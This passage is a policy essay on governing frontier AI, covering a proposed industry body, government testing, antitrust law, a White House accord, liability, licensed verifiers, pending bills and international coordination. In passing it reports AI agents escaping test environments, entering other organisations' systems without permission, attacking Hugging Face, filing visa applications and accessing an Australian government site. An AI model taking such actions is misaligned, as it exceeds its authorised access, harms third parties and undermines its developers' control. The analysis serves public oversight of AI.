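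But the SEC then helped write a law that gave the brokers' association power over its members, and the White House doesn't seem to have offered anything comparable. The White House's condition that the industry agree first also meant that a company opposed to the body could prevent it by disagreeing. The IETF and ISO both have procedures to stop a single objector from doing this, but the AI companies had no chair who could declare rough consensus despite Meta's objection.

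### What SAFA would do

Li lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task could do the most to fill the gap that the state laws leave. A company that has promised to let outsiders test its models before release can keep that promise by giving two researchers access to a chatbot for an afternoon. A usable standard would specify how many weeks the testers get, whether they can try the model without its safety filters, how much computing power they can use, and who may edit their report. An inspector could then check whether the company had complied without judging whether its effort was "meaningful".

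SAFA would be less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. FINRA is backed by a statute, compulsory membership and a public supervisor, and the September plan for SAFA included none of these. Stan reports that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. A broker expelled from FINRA has to stop trading, but a developer expelled from SAFA could still release its next model. At this stage SAFA looks more like the dealers' committee that preserved the brokers' code after 1935, which had rules but no legal way to enforce them.

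Li reports that the working group had discussed several people for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of the people discussed had not been approached. JRJ reports that the three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

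SAFA does not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive by early December. Private work may well have continued, and the companies' own target allowed for early 2027. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, doubted that another organisation would solve much, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to worries about risk. The doubt is fair, because three of the Forum's four founders are also planning SAFA, and the Forum has not set a minimum standard for its members in three years.

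### CAISI and the question of who tests

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. CAISI depends on these agreements for access to the models, and it has no power to stop a release after an unfavourable result.

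SAFA's planners had not decided whether to run tests as well. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models now need, and wanted additional tests. Hassabis's argument about money supports them, because an industry body could offer engineers much higher salaries than a federal agency. But CAISI doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, and as part of the government it can more easily work with people who hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks.

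| | CAISI | SAFA, as planned in September | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Five with agreements by May 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Six signatories |
| Tests models before release | Yes, by agreement | Undecided | Not required |
| Role of outside auditors | None | SAFA would set their qualifications | Each company engages its own |
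| Penalties | None | Not set out | None |

Two testers could be better than one if they check each other's work. But if each assumed the other was covering a particular danger, nobody might test for it, much as public bodies each left LIBOR's false rates for another to deal with. A published list of which body tests for which danger would cost almost nothing and would reveal such gaps. Alternatively, SAFA could write the test methods and CAISI could apply them, which would at least prevent the companies from grading the results.

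### Membership and open models

According to Li, SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The three founders would therefore help decide which of their competitors' models must be evaluated. A low threshold could burden small companies that pose little danger, and a high one could let a capable rival avoid the expense that the founders bear.

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The founders could address his objection by giving smaller companies and outsiders enough seats to outvote them. The NASD changed its board in this way, but only after federal investigations.

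The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, though a model that reached the capability threshold could be covered later. Open models are in one respect the easiest to evaluate, because anyone can download their weights, so SAFA could test them without asking permission. But the test would come after the release, and if it found a dangerous flaw, the developer couldn't recall the copies or stop users from removing its filters. A company that finds such a flaw in a model on its own servers can switch the model off or add a filter.

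An incident-reporting rule would also work differently for open models. OpenAI can check its logs to see what an agent did, but a developer whose model runs on other people's computers may learn of an attack only from news reports. A standard that requires every developer to monitor use would in effect ban open models, while one that exempts open models would leave out systems that may be just as capable. The least unfair rule would probably require the same tests of dangerous capabilities for both kinds of model, and require developers of open models to complete them before publishing the weights.

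A US industry body could do little about a foreign company that ignored it. On 22 September, Stan reports, twenty-one governments and the EU asked for international supervision of frontier AI. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that national and international standards were needed. A good American test could spread abroad, as American container sizes did through ISO, but only if foreign developers had some reason to use it.

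### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept joint safety standards because buyers benefit from them, but look closely at how the companies wrote them and how they affect outsiders.

Companies can block a standard by packing the vote, as makers of steel pipe did in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for protecting wires in buildings. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as lawful lobbying. The case gives SAFA a legal as well as an ethical reason to have open membership and balanced voting.

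The risk depends a good deal on what the companies agree to do:

1. They could publish a common method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks. This carries little risk, since each company still decides what to release.
2. They could set a pass mark and certify models that reach it. They would then need objective criteria and an appeals procedure, because a rival that failed would have grounds to complain.
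3. They could agree not to sell computing power to a developer without a certificate. This would give SAFA something like the card networks' power over shops, but it could look like a boycott, especially since Google is a major seller of computing power.
4. They could agree to slow down. This is the most dangerous legally, because competitors would be promising one another to limit what they produce.

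On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. They argue that competition itself makes the technology more dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a similar argument from an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering could kill people. The Court ruled that a defence based on the harm of competition itself was for Congress to consider, not the courts. A company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic says it did in November.

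White House approval would not protect the companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it, but the court held that officials' approval gave them no immunity. Stockbrokers have had better protection because Congress put the SEC in charge of their rules. In 1975 the court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law, largely because the SEC supervised them. A SAFA without government oversight would therefore lack legal protection as well as power over its members.

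A 2004 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a standard against its harm to competition, and spares standards bodies that have registered with the government from paying triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, which three competitors meeting in private would not have. The law protects only the body, so people could still sue its member companies.

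The antitrust authorities may be sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, also helps to lead the White House task force that oversees the September accord. But a private company, such as a rival that has lost business, can bring an antitrust suit without the FTC's permission.

### The September accord

Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House on 29 September and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Zuckerberg and Huang had both reportedly opposed the joint body, so their signatures suggest that the accord committed them to much less than the joint body would have.

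Each company committed to controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour and keep it from hacking other systems, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes these four commitments almost in full.

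Suppose a company wants to measure how well a new model can hack. It builds a copy of a corporate network for the model to attack, and the copy is supposed to have no internet connection.

1. The controls are the barrier around the copy and an alarm that sounds if the model gets through.
2. The internal team deliberately opens a gap and finds that the alarm doesn't sound.
3. The outside auditor runs a similar check, perhaps without warning, and reports whether the internal team would have noticed.
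4. The board committee reads both reports and asks, a month later, whether the alarm now works.

This routine would have been useful in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. But the accord's wording doesn't require anyone to check an alarm in this way. It doesn't specify how often auditors must test, how much they may see, or whether the public will learn what they find.

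The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they gave no date or condition for doing so, and a fallback rule needs both to put pressure on anyone.

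The promises might still have some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and might treat a broken public promise as deception. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and plaintiffs in a later case of that kind could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. Like the Canadian chemical firms, the AI companies therefore took at least a small legal risk by signing.

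The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and update the standards as models improve, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). This is close to part of SAFA's job, and the signatories include Meta and Nvidia. If the meetings produced real standards, SAFA might be unnecessary, or the six companies might adopt it as their secretariat. If they didn't, each group could say the work belonged to the other.

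### The December dates

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and therefore knows FINRA well. The force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

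The accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the four goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the deadlines that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took on xAI's commitments.

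| Deadline | What each company committed to | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
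| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict they are, and whether companies share them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is keeping its promises | What the committee must do about a bad report |

The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards that the auditors will check. This may be for a practical reason, since a good auditor takes time to recruit and can point out weaknesses early. But an auditor who helps to write the standards will later be judging their own work. Because the standards are internal, there could also be six different ones. A company with a lenient standard could pass its audit while one with a strict standard failed, as already happens with certificates under ISO/IEC 42001.

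Each company will also choose and pay its auditor. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants they audited concealed most of the violations. AI auditors may behave better, because only a few organisations can do this work and they have reputations to protect. METR, for example, publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. But the market also has few buyers, and an auditor that loses one of six clients loses a large share of its income. The task force could pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to companies, which would remove most of the pressure to please clients without requiring anyone to agree on a technical standard.

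In 2005 the New York Fed got derivatives dealers to set target dates for cutting their backlog of old confirmations. The targets worked quickly, but the dealers had promised to reduce something that could be counted, and monthly figures showed whether it was shrinking. The AI companies have promised to hire people, publish plans and hold meetings, all of which they could do without making any model safer. A comparable measure for them might be the share of deliberate escape attempts that a company's monitoring catches, or the number of hours between an incident and a report to the government.

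Even so, the dates are an improvement on the accord alone. By early January, outsiders should be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and any company without one will have publicly broken a specific promise. All six also have the same dates, so no company has to worry that it alone is paying for an audit.

### The arguments over self-regulation

The main arguments for letting the companies govern themselves are that they know the models best and can change a test as soon as it becomes useless. Another is that they have the money to run the tests. Congress hasn't offered an obvious alternative. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said new technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted by NPR, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including the freedom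 to develop better safety methods.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks. His criticism is strong where a precaution is expensive. A company can afford an internal safety team whatever its rivals do, but if an auditor recommends a six-month delay, the company may lose its customers to a competitor with a more lenient auditor. Neither the accord nor the reported plan for SAFA provides for that situation.

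The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", as did Zuckerberg, while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". A proposal for binding audits would show which companies see the accord as a first step and which signed it to avoid regulation, because the first group should support the proposal and the second should resist it.

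The Cato Institute complains that SEC supervision has slowed FINRA down, which is an argument for keeping SAFA private. A voluntary SAFA would also avoid the constitutional lawsuits that FINRA now faces, since a company that disliked its decisions could leave. But brokers could also leave the voluntary associations that existed before 1938, so those who cheated their customers had little to fear from them. And government approval can be quick, as it was when the SEC approved Nasdaq's new trading rules.

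Graham Steele's warning that self-regulation can lock in established firms supports Gomez's complaint about a cartel. If a government body had to approve SAFA's membership rules and thresholds, Cohere could object to someone other than its competitors, and the founders would have a better defence against an antitrust suit. The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight, so they may have understood this before the draft order stalled. They could still prepare SAFA for public supervision later by publishing its rules, keeping proper records of its decisions and inviting CAISI to its meetings from the start.

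## Proposals for ending the wait in frontier AI

Neither the September accord nor the plan for SAFA gives anyone outside the companies the power to decide how safe a frontier model must be. Several proposals would give that power to courts, licensed private bodies, a federal regulator, neutral auditors or foreign governments. Most of them need a legislature to act first, so they could simply move the wait from the companies to Congress or a parliament.

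### Courts and insurers

Liability needs the least new law, because American courts already hear claims that a company's carelessness hurt someone. A voluntary standard can matter a good deal in such a case:

1. A developer's AI agent escapes from a test and wipes another company's records. The company sues, and must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
2. Its expert witness produces a published standard that calls for a monthly check of the alarm around the test. The developer's own logs show no check for a year.
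3. The jury may treat this as evidence of carelessness. The developer can reply that it protected the test in some other way that worked as well.
4. If the developer had followed the standard, it could have used that as evidence of care. The other company could still have argued that the standard was too weak.

A firm can be held liable for carelessness even if most of its industry is just as careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges of coal in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them.

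Liability can also discourage companies from writing standards. A developer that helps draft a demanding standard gives future plaintiffs a benchmark for judging its conduct, which is what worried the Canadian chemical firms' lawyers. Without a standard, an injured company has to prove from scratch what reasonable care would have been. Developers will therefore want a standard mainly if they expect courts to set a worse one.

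Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the first substantive rules for AI might come from judges and juries with no particular expertise, ruling on the peculiar facts of whichever cases reached them. Ball means this as an objection to relying on liability, but the prospect could also work like a fallback rule and push developers to agree on something sensible first. Such a fallback would develop slowly, though, because Ball points out that nearly all such cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so few of them produce a precedent that other companies can follow.

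Ball mainly objects to holding developers liable for what their customers do. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will be just as basic a technology, with an even wider range of misuses. Victims would also sue whoever had the most money. If someone did damage with Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Developers of open models would be even worse off, because a plaintiff could always argue that a closed model would have allowed better safeguards.

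These are good arguments against liability for misuse, but they don't apply to a model that causes harm on its own. Ball accepts that if a model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people, its developer should probably face a lawsuit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That is close to the case Ball accepts and to the class action over the attack on Hugging Face.

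Insurers could turn the threat of lawsuits into routine checks. In the 1890s American fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because they had to pay for fire damage. An insurer could likewise refuse liability coverage to an AI developer that had not passed an audit.

But fire insurers had plenty of fires to learn from. Suppose six AI developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. If each had a 5% chance of causing one in any year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 21% chance of such a clean record. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, a clean record would be almost certain. For a loss of $10 billion, a 5% chance implies a yearly premium of at least $500 million for each developer, while a 0.01% chance implies $1 million. An insurer couldn't tell from the record which to charge. One flaw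 in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas a fire in Chicago doesn't make one in Boston more likely.

Uncertainty of this kind has driven insurers out of markets before. In the 1980s, Ball writes, makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment could not afford liability insurance or could not get it at all. AI developers have another reason not to buy it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A $10 billion judgment would cost it less than 1% of that, so it could pay its own claims, and then no insurer could insist on an audit. A much bigger disaster could cost more than any company could pay, and a company has little financial reason to prepare for losses it could not cover.

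The way the United States insures nuclear reactors offers a partial solution. Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident in full, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money above the private cover. It later replaced most of that promise with a shared fund. If an accident costs more than the plant owner's insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, so each has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to want a common standard even if nobody could price the risk accurately. However, the liability cap is a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear any costs above it. Only Congress could make AI developers join such a fund.

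### Private regulators under licence

Ball's 2025 proposal would reward frontier developers for meeting standards by limiting their liability. A government would authorise several private bodies to set the standards and check compliance. A developer that chose to join and met its body's standard would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by its customers, but not from other claims.

The certificate would cover the company rather than each model. Ball argues that developers now adjust their models almost weekly, and that laws defining a frontier model by the size of its initial training missed a new kind of model that gained much of its ability from later training. Certifiers could also pass safety research between rivals, who might face antitrust trouble if they shared it directly.

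A legislature has to move first, because only a statute can grant the protection from misuse claims. Developers may then wait to see how courts rule. Suppose certification costs a developer $40 million a year, and it expects misuse claims to cost it $25 million. The developer will stay out. If a jury then orders a rival to pay an enormous sum and the developer raises its estimate to $60 million, joining becomes worthwhile. The protection is worth more to developers when they expect to lose more in lawsuits, so this proposal depends on a credible threat of liability.

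Competition between certifiers raises a more serious problem. If one requires three months of outside testing, another accepts two weeks, and both certificates give the same protection, most developers will be tempted by the second. Ball recognises that this could lead to a race to the bottom and proposes government oversight and other safeguards, but still wants several certifiers because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

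The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would license "independent verification organisations" to assess the largest developers. Its supporters include Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verification and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. Fathom argues that the verifiers would compete over methods but be held to one public standard, and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers this to fixing technical standards in law, because he thinks verifiers could keep up with changes in the models.

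The public standard is loose because the result depends on the verifier's estimate of risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill required safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $50 billion of benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 10% expects a loss of $100 billion and fails it. The developer will want to hire the first verifier, even though both applied the same standard.

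Threatening to revoke a verifier's licence works best against mistakes that soon show, such as overlooking frequent small failures. A verifier that underestimates the risk of a rare disaster may look competent for years. The July bill would have had Congress's auditors report annually on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Those reports would help, but repeating some of the verifiers' tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat, would catch more.

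### A federal regulator that can block a model

Three serious bills on frontier AI are now before Congress or in draft. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues point out that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

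| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The regulator sets minimum contents for companies' frameworks, but there are no binding federal safety standards for models | The regulator sets up the evaluations that a model needs for approval | The government sets safety standards that models must meet |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
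| Power to block | Emergency orders | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
| Timing | Three sets of rules within 180 days, in the July text | Approval before each release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |

The July text of FRONTIER shows how an emergency block might work:

1. A verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
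2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
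5. Ignoring an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

Critics of such powers worry that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The fear is reasonable, and recent Supreme Court rulings have strengthened it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that these rulings have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence and weakened their expertise. FRONTIER's time limits, hearings and court review are a decent safeguard, since a Secretary with a political motive would have to keep producing evidence before a judge.

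The same limits could leave the government waiting for proof. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that is narrower still in some ways. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The catastrophe would have to be on much the same scale as in California's law. Officials would need a test that everyone accepted to show such a risk, and no such test exists for most of these dangers.

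MONITOR requires approval before release, so if nobody can agree on how to measure a model's help with biological weapons, the developer has to wait and loses sales every week. Under an emergency power, by contrast, the model stays on the market while officials look for evidence. Licensing thus gives the companies with the most expertise a strong reason to help finish the tests. They would also have a reason to press for easy tests, or to ask Congress to postpone the whole system, as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

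Under SAFE AI, the furthest-reaching of the three bills, government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally. CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. SAFE AI is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Sara Jacobs, said that "no industry gets to police itself" when announcing the bill's outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

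Its weakness is the 18-month delay. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, most duties would begin in July 2028. That is a long time in a field where Anthropic revises its own safety policy every few months, and it may be too long given the danger. It may also be too little time to draft the standards, since the European standards bodies missed a longer deadline. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring incident reports and access for evaluators sooner.

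All three bills depend on work that nobody has finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, identifies the same problem in the blueprint. Its duties have to be carried out in sequence, because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not exist yet. FRONTIER's 180-day deadlines would fall on a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, warns that the bill does little to set up the office that would have to meet them. Trahan's summary lists no consequence for missing the deadlines.

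The three current bills avoid one kind of wait because none of them overrides stronger state laws. California and New York can keep enforcing and tightening theirs while Congress decides. The July version of FRONTIER, by contrast, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. Developers may dislike having several sets of rules, but that dislike gives them a reason to want a good federal one.

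### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

Two of the three bills would leave private verifiers to check whether developers meet the standard. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer would have hired its own verifier. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

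The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes to take that choice away. Congress would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which would do four things:

1. Oversee the firms that audit AI developers.
2. Accredit auditors against minimum standards of competence and independence.
3. Collect fees from the industry and use them to support auditors, including new ones.
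4. Assign each audit to an auditor, so that neither side picks the other.

The proposal compares this to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, but it goes further, because those companies still pick their own auditors. Its closest precedent is the successful experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Congress has to act first, and then developers have to opt in to paying the fees, which is the weakest part of the plan. If the clearinghouse costs $60 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each pays $10 million. If three drop out, the other three pay $20 million each, while those that left still benefit from any general rise in public trust. The developers with the most to hide are also likely to be among those that leave. Participation could be voluntary in the first year, but the clearinghouse would probably soon need compulsory fees, or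 a rule that government agencies buy only from developers that take part.

Random assignment may also send the wrong auditor. Few people can judge whether a model helps with virology, and fewer still can also keep its weights and the test questions secret. Companies have already resisted milder plans. An industry critic of an early draft of FRONTIER complained of its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The clearinghouse could address most of these concerns by choosing at random only among auditors with the right skills and security clearance, and by letting a developer object to an auditor with a conflict of interest. At first, only two or three auditors might qualify for biology, but the developer still would not know which one it would get, and this removes much of the reward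 for being lenient.

Neutral auditors would still lack an agreed pass mark, but the plan could make their disagreements public. If the clearinghouse sent two auditors to the same model and only one passed it, the clearinghouse could publish their reasons and use them to make the test more precise. Nobody gets that information when each developer hires one auditor and keeps the report private.

### Can Australia move global developers?

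Congress may do nothing for years, but a foreign government can impose conditions on anyone who sells to its citizens. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes Australian Medicare statistics. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory duties for frontier developers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six:

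- keep security controls in place while developing and running models
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update practices as standards change

A new regulator would enforce the proposed requirements. The government expects to legislate in early 2027, but it has not yet published a bill or decided the penalties or exactly which companies the law will cover. It has also suggested making it a criminal offence for AI companies to fail to prevent harm.

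Australia has less than 2% of the world economy. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year worldwide, including $1 billion from Australia. It would gladly spend $20 million on an evaluation to keep that business. But it wouldn't delay a new model worldwide for six months if that cost it $10 billion. It would more likely release the model late in Australia, or not release it there at all. In February 2021, Facebook similarly blocked news for its Australian users in protest at a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. The law still passed and publishers got some money, so both sides could claim to have won.

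A small market is therefore most likely to succeed with duties that cost little or that developers already owe to somebody else. Most of Australia's six duties fit this description. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law already require safety frameworks and incident reports, and a company that protects its model weights to satisfy one government doesn't have to protect them again for another. Independent evaluation is the exception, because neither California's law nor the September accord specifies who may evaluate a model, for how long and with what access. If Australia specified these terms, other governments could copy the text.

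The list also shows that Australia might wait for American or European tests. A duty to keep up with changing standards assumes that someone is writing them, and a small regulator will be tempted to adopt foreign tests when they arrive. Australia also lacks the influence that Britain and the United States had when their 1987 pact on bank capital led other countries to follow. California is better placed because several leading developers have their headquarters there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the way California carries out its frontier law will affect AI governance around the world. In November the state also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies.

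### Joint action, and China

Several governments acting together would have more influence than Australia alone. In September, twenty-one governments and the EU called for international supervision of frontier AI. The EU gives the group a large market, but supervision would be hard to achieve because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, would have to admit inspectors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, made a similar appeal to the US government, asking it to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

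The governments could begin without either country's permission by making the same evaluation a condition of sale in all their markets. Each may hesitate because it fears that developers will withhold their best models from whoever goes first. An agreement could deal with this assurance problem by taking effect only once enough countries had signed, for instance when they accounted for a quarter of developers' sales. A developer could leave a single market such as Australia, but it would be unlikely to give up that much of its business.

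They would need a common test, and government AI safety institutes are the obvious bodies to write one. Institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU, including Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States, formed a network in November 2024. Their first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. Running the same test in several countries is useful even if the model is harmless. If Singapore and Britain get different scores, the instructions have left something out, and the institutes can find the omission before a developer raises it in a legal dispute.

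Institutes can do this without a new law, so it may be the easiest first step. But they depend on developers for early access to closed models, and on their governments for money and permission. Some of the most important tests concern weapons, and intelligence agencies won't want to share the questions with ten governments. The institutes could keep those questions secret and still publish the rest of the method, including how long testers should try, what tools they may use and how they should score the answers.

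China was not a founding member of the network. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but neither step commits Chinese developers to tests by foreigners. At home, China has already set a pass mark, which American and European officials find difficult to do. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document telling providers of public chatbots to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. But the questions mostly concern political and other forbidden content, where the Chinese government knows what it wants. The document is evidence that a state can act quickly when it knows what to measure, but it gives little indication of how China would measure help with a biological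 weapon.

The usual objection to any Western standard is that Chinese developers would ignore it and gain an advantage. This objection is stronger against a burdensome rule, such as a long delay before release, than against a shared test for dangers that would threaten China too. Testing can also start without a treaty, because many leading Chinese models are open and a foreign institute can download and examine them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. If an institute published its method along with the scores, DeepSeek could run the same test on its next model before releasing the weights.
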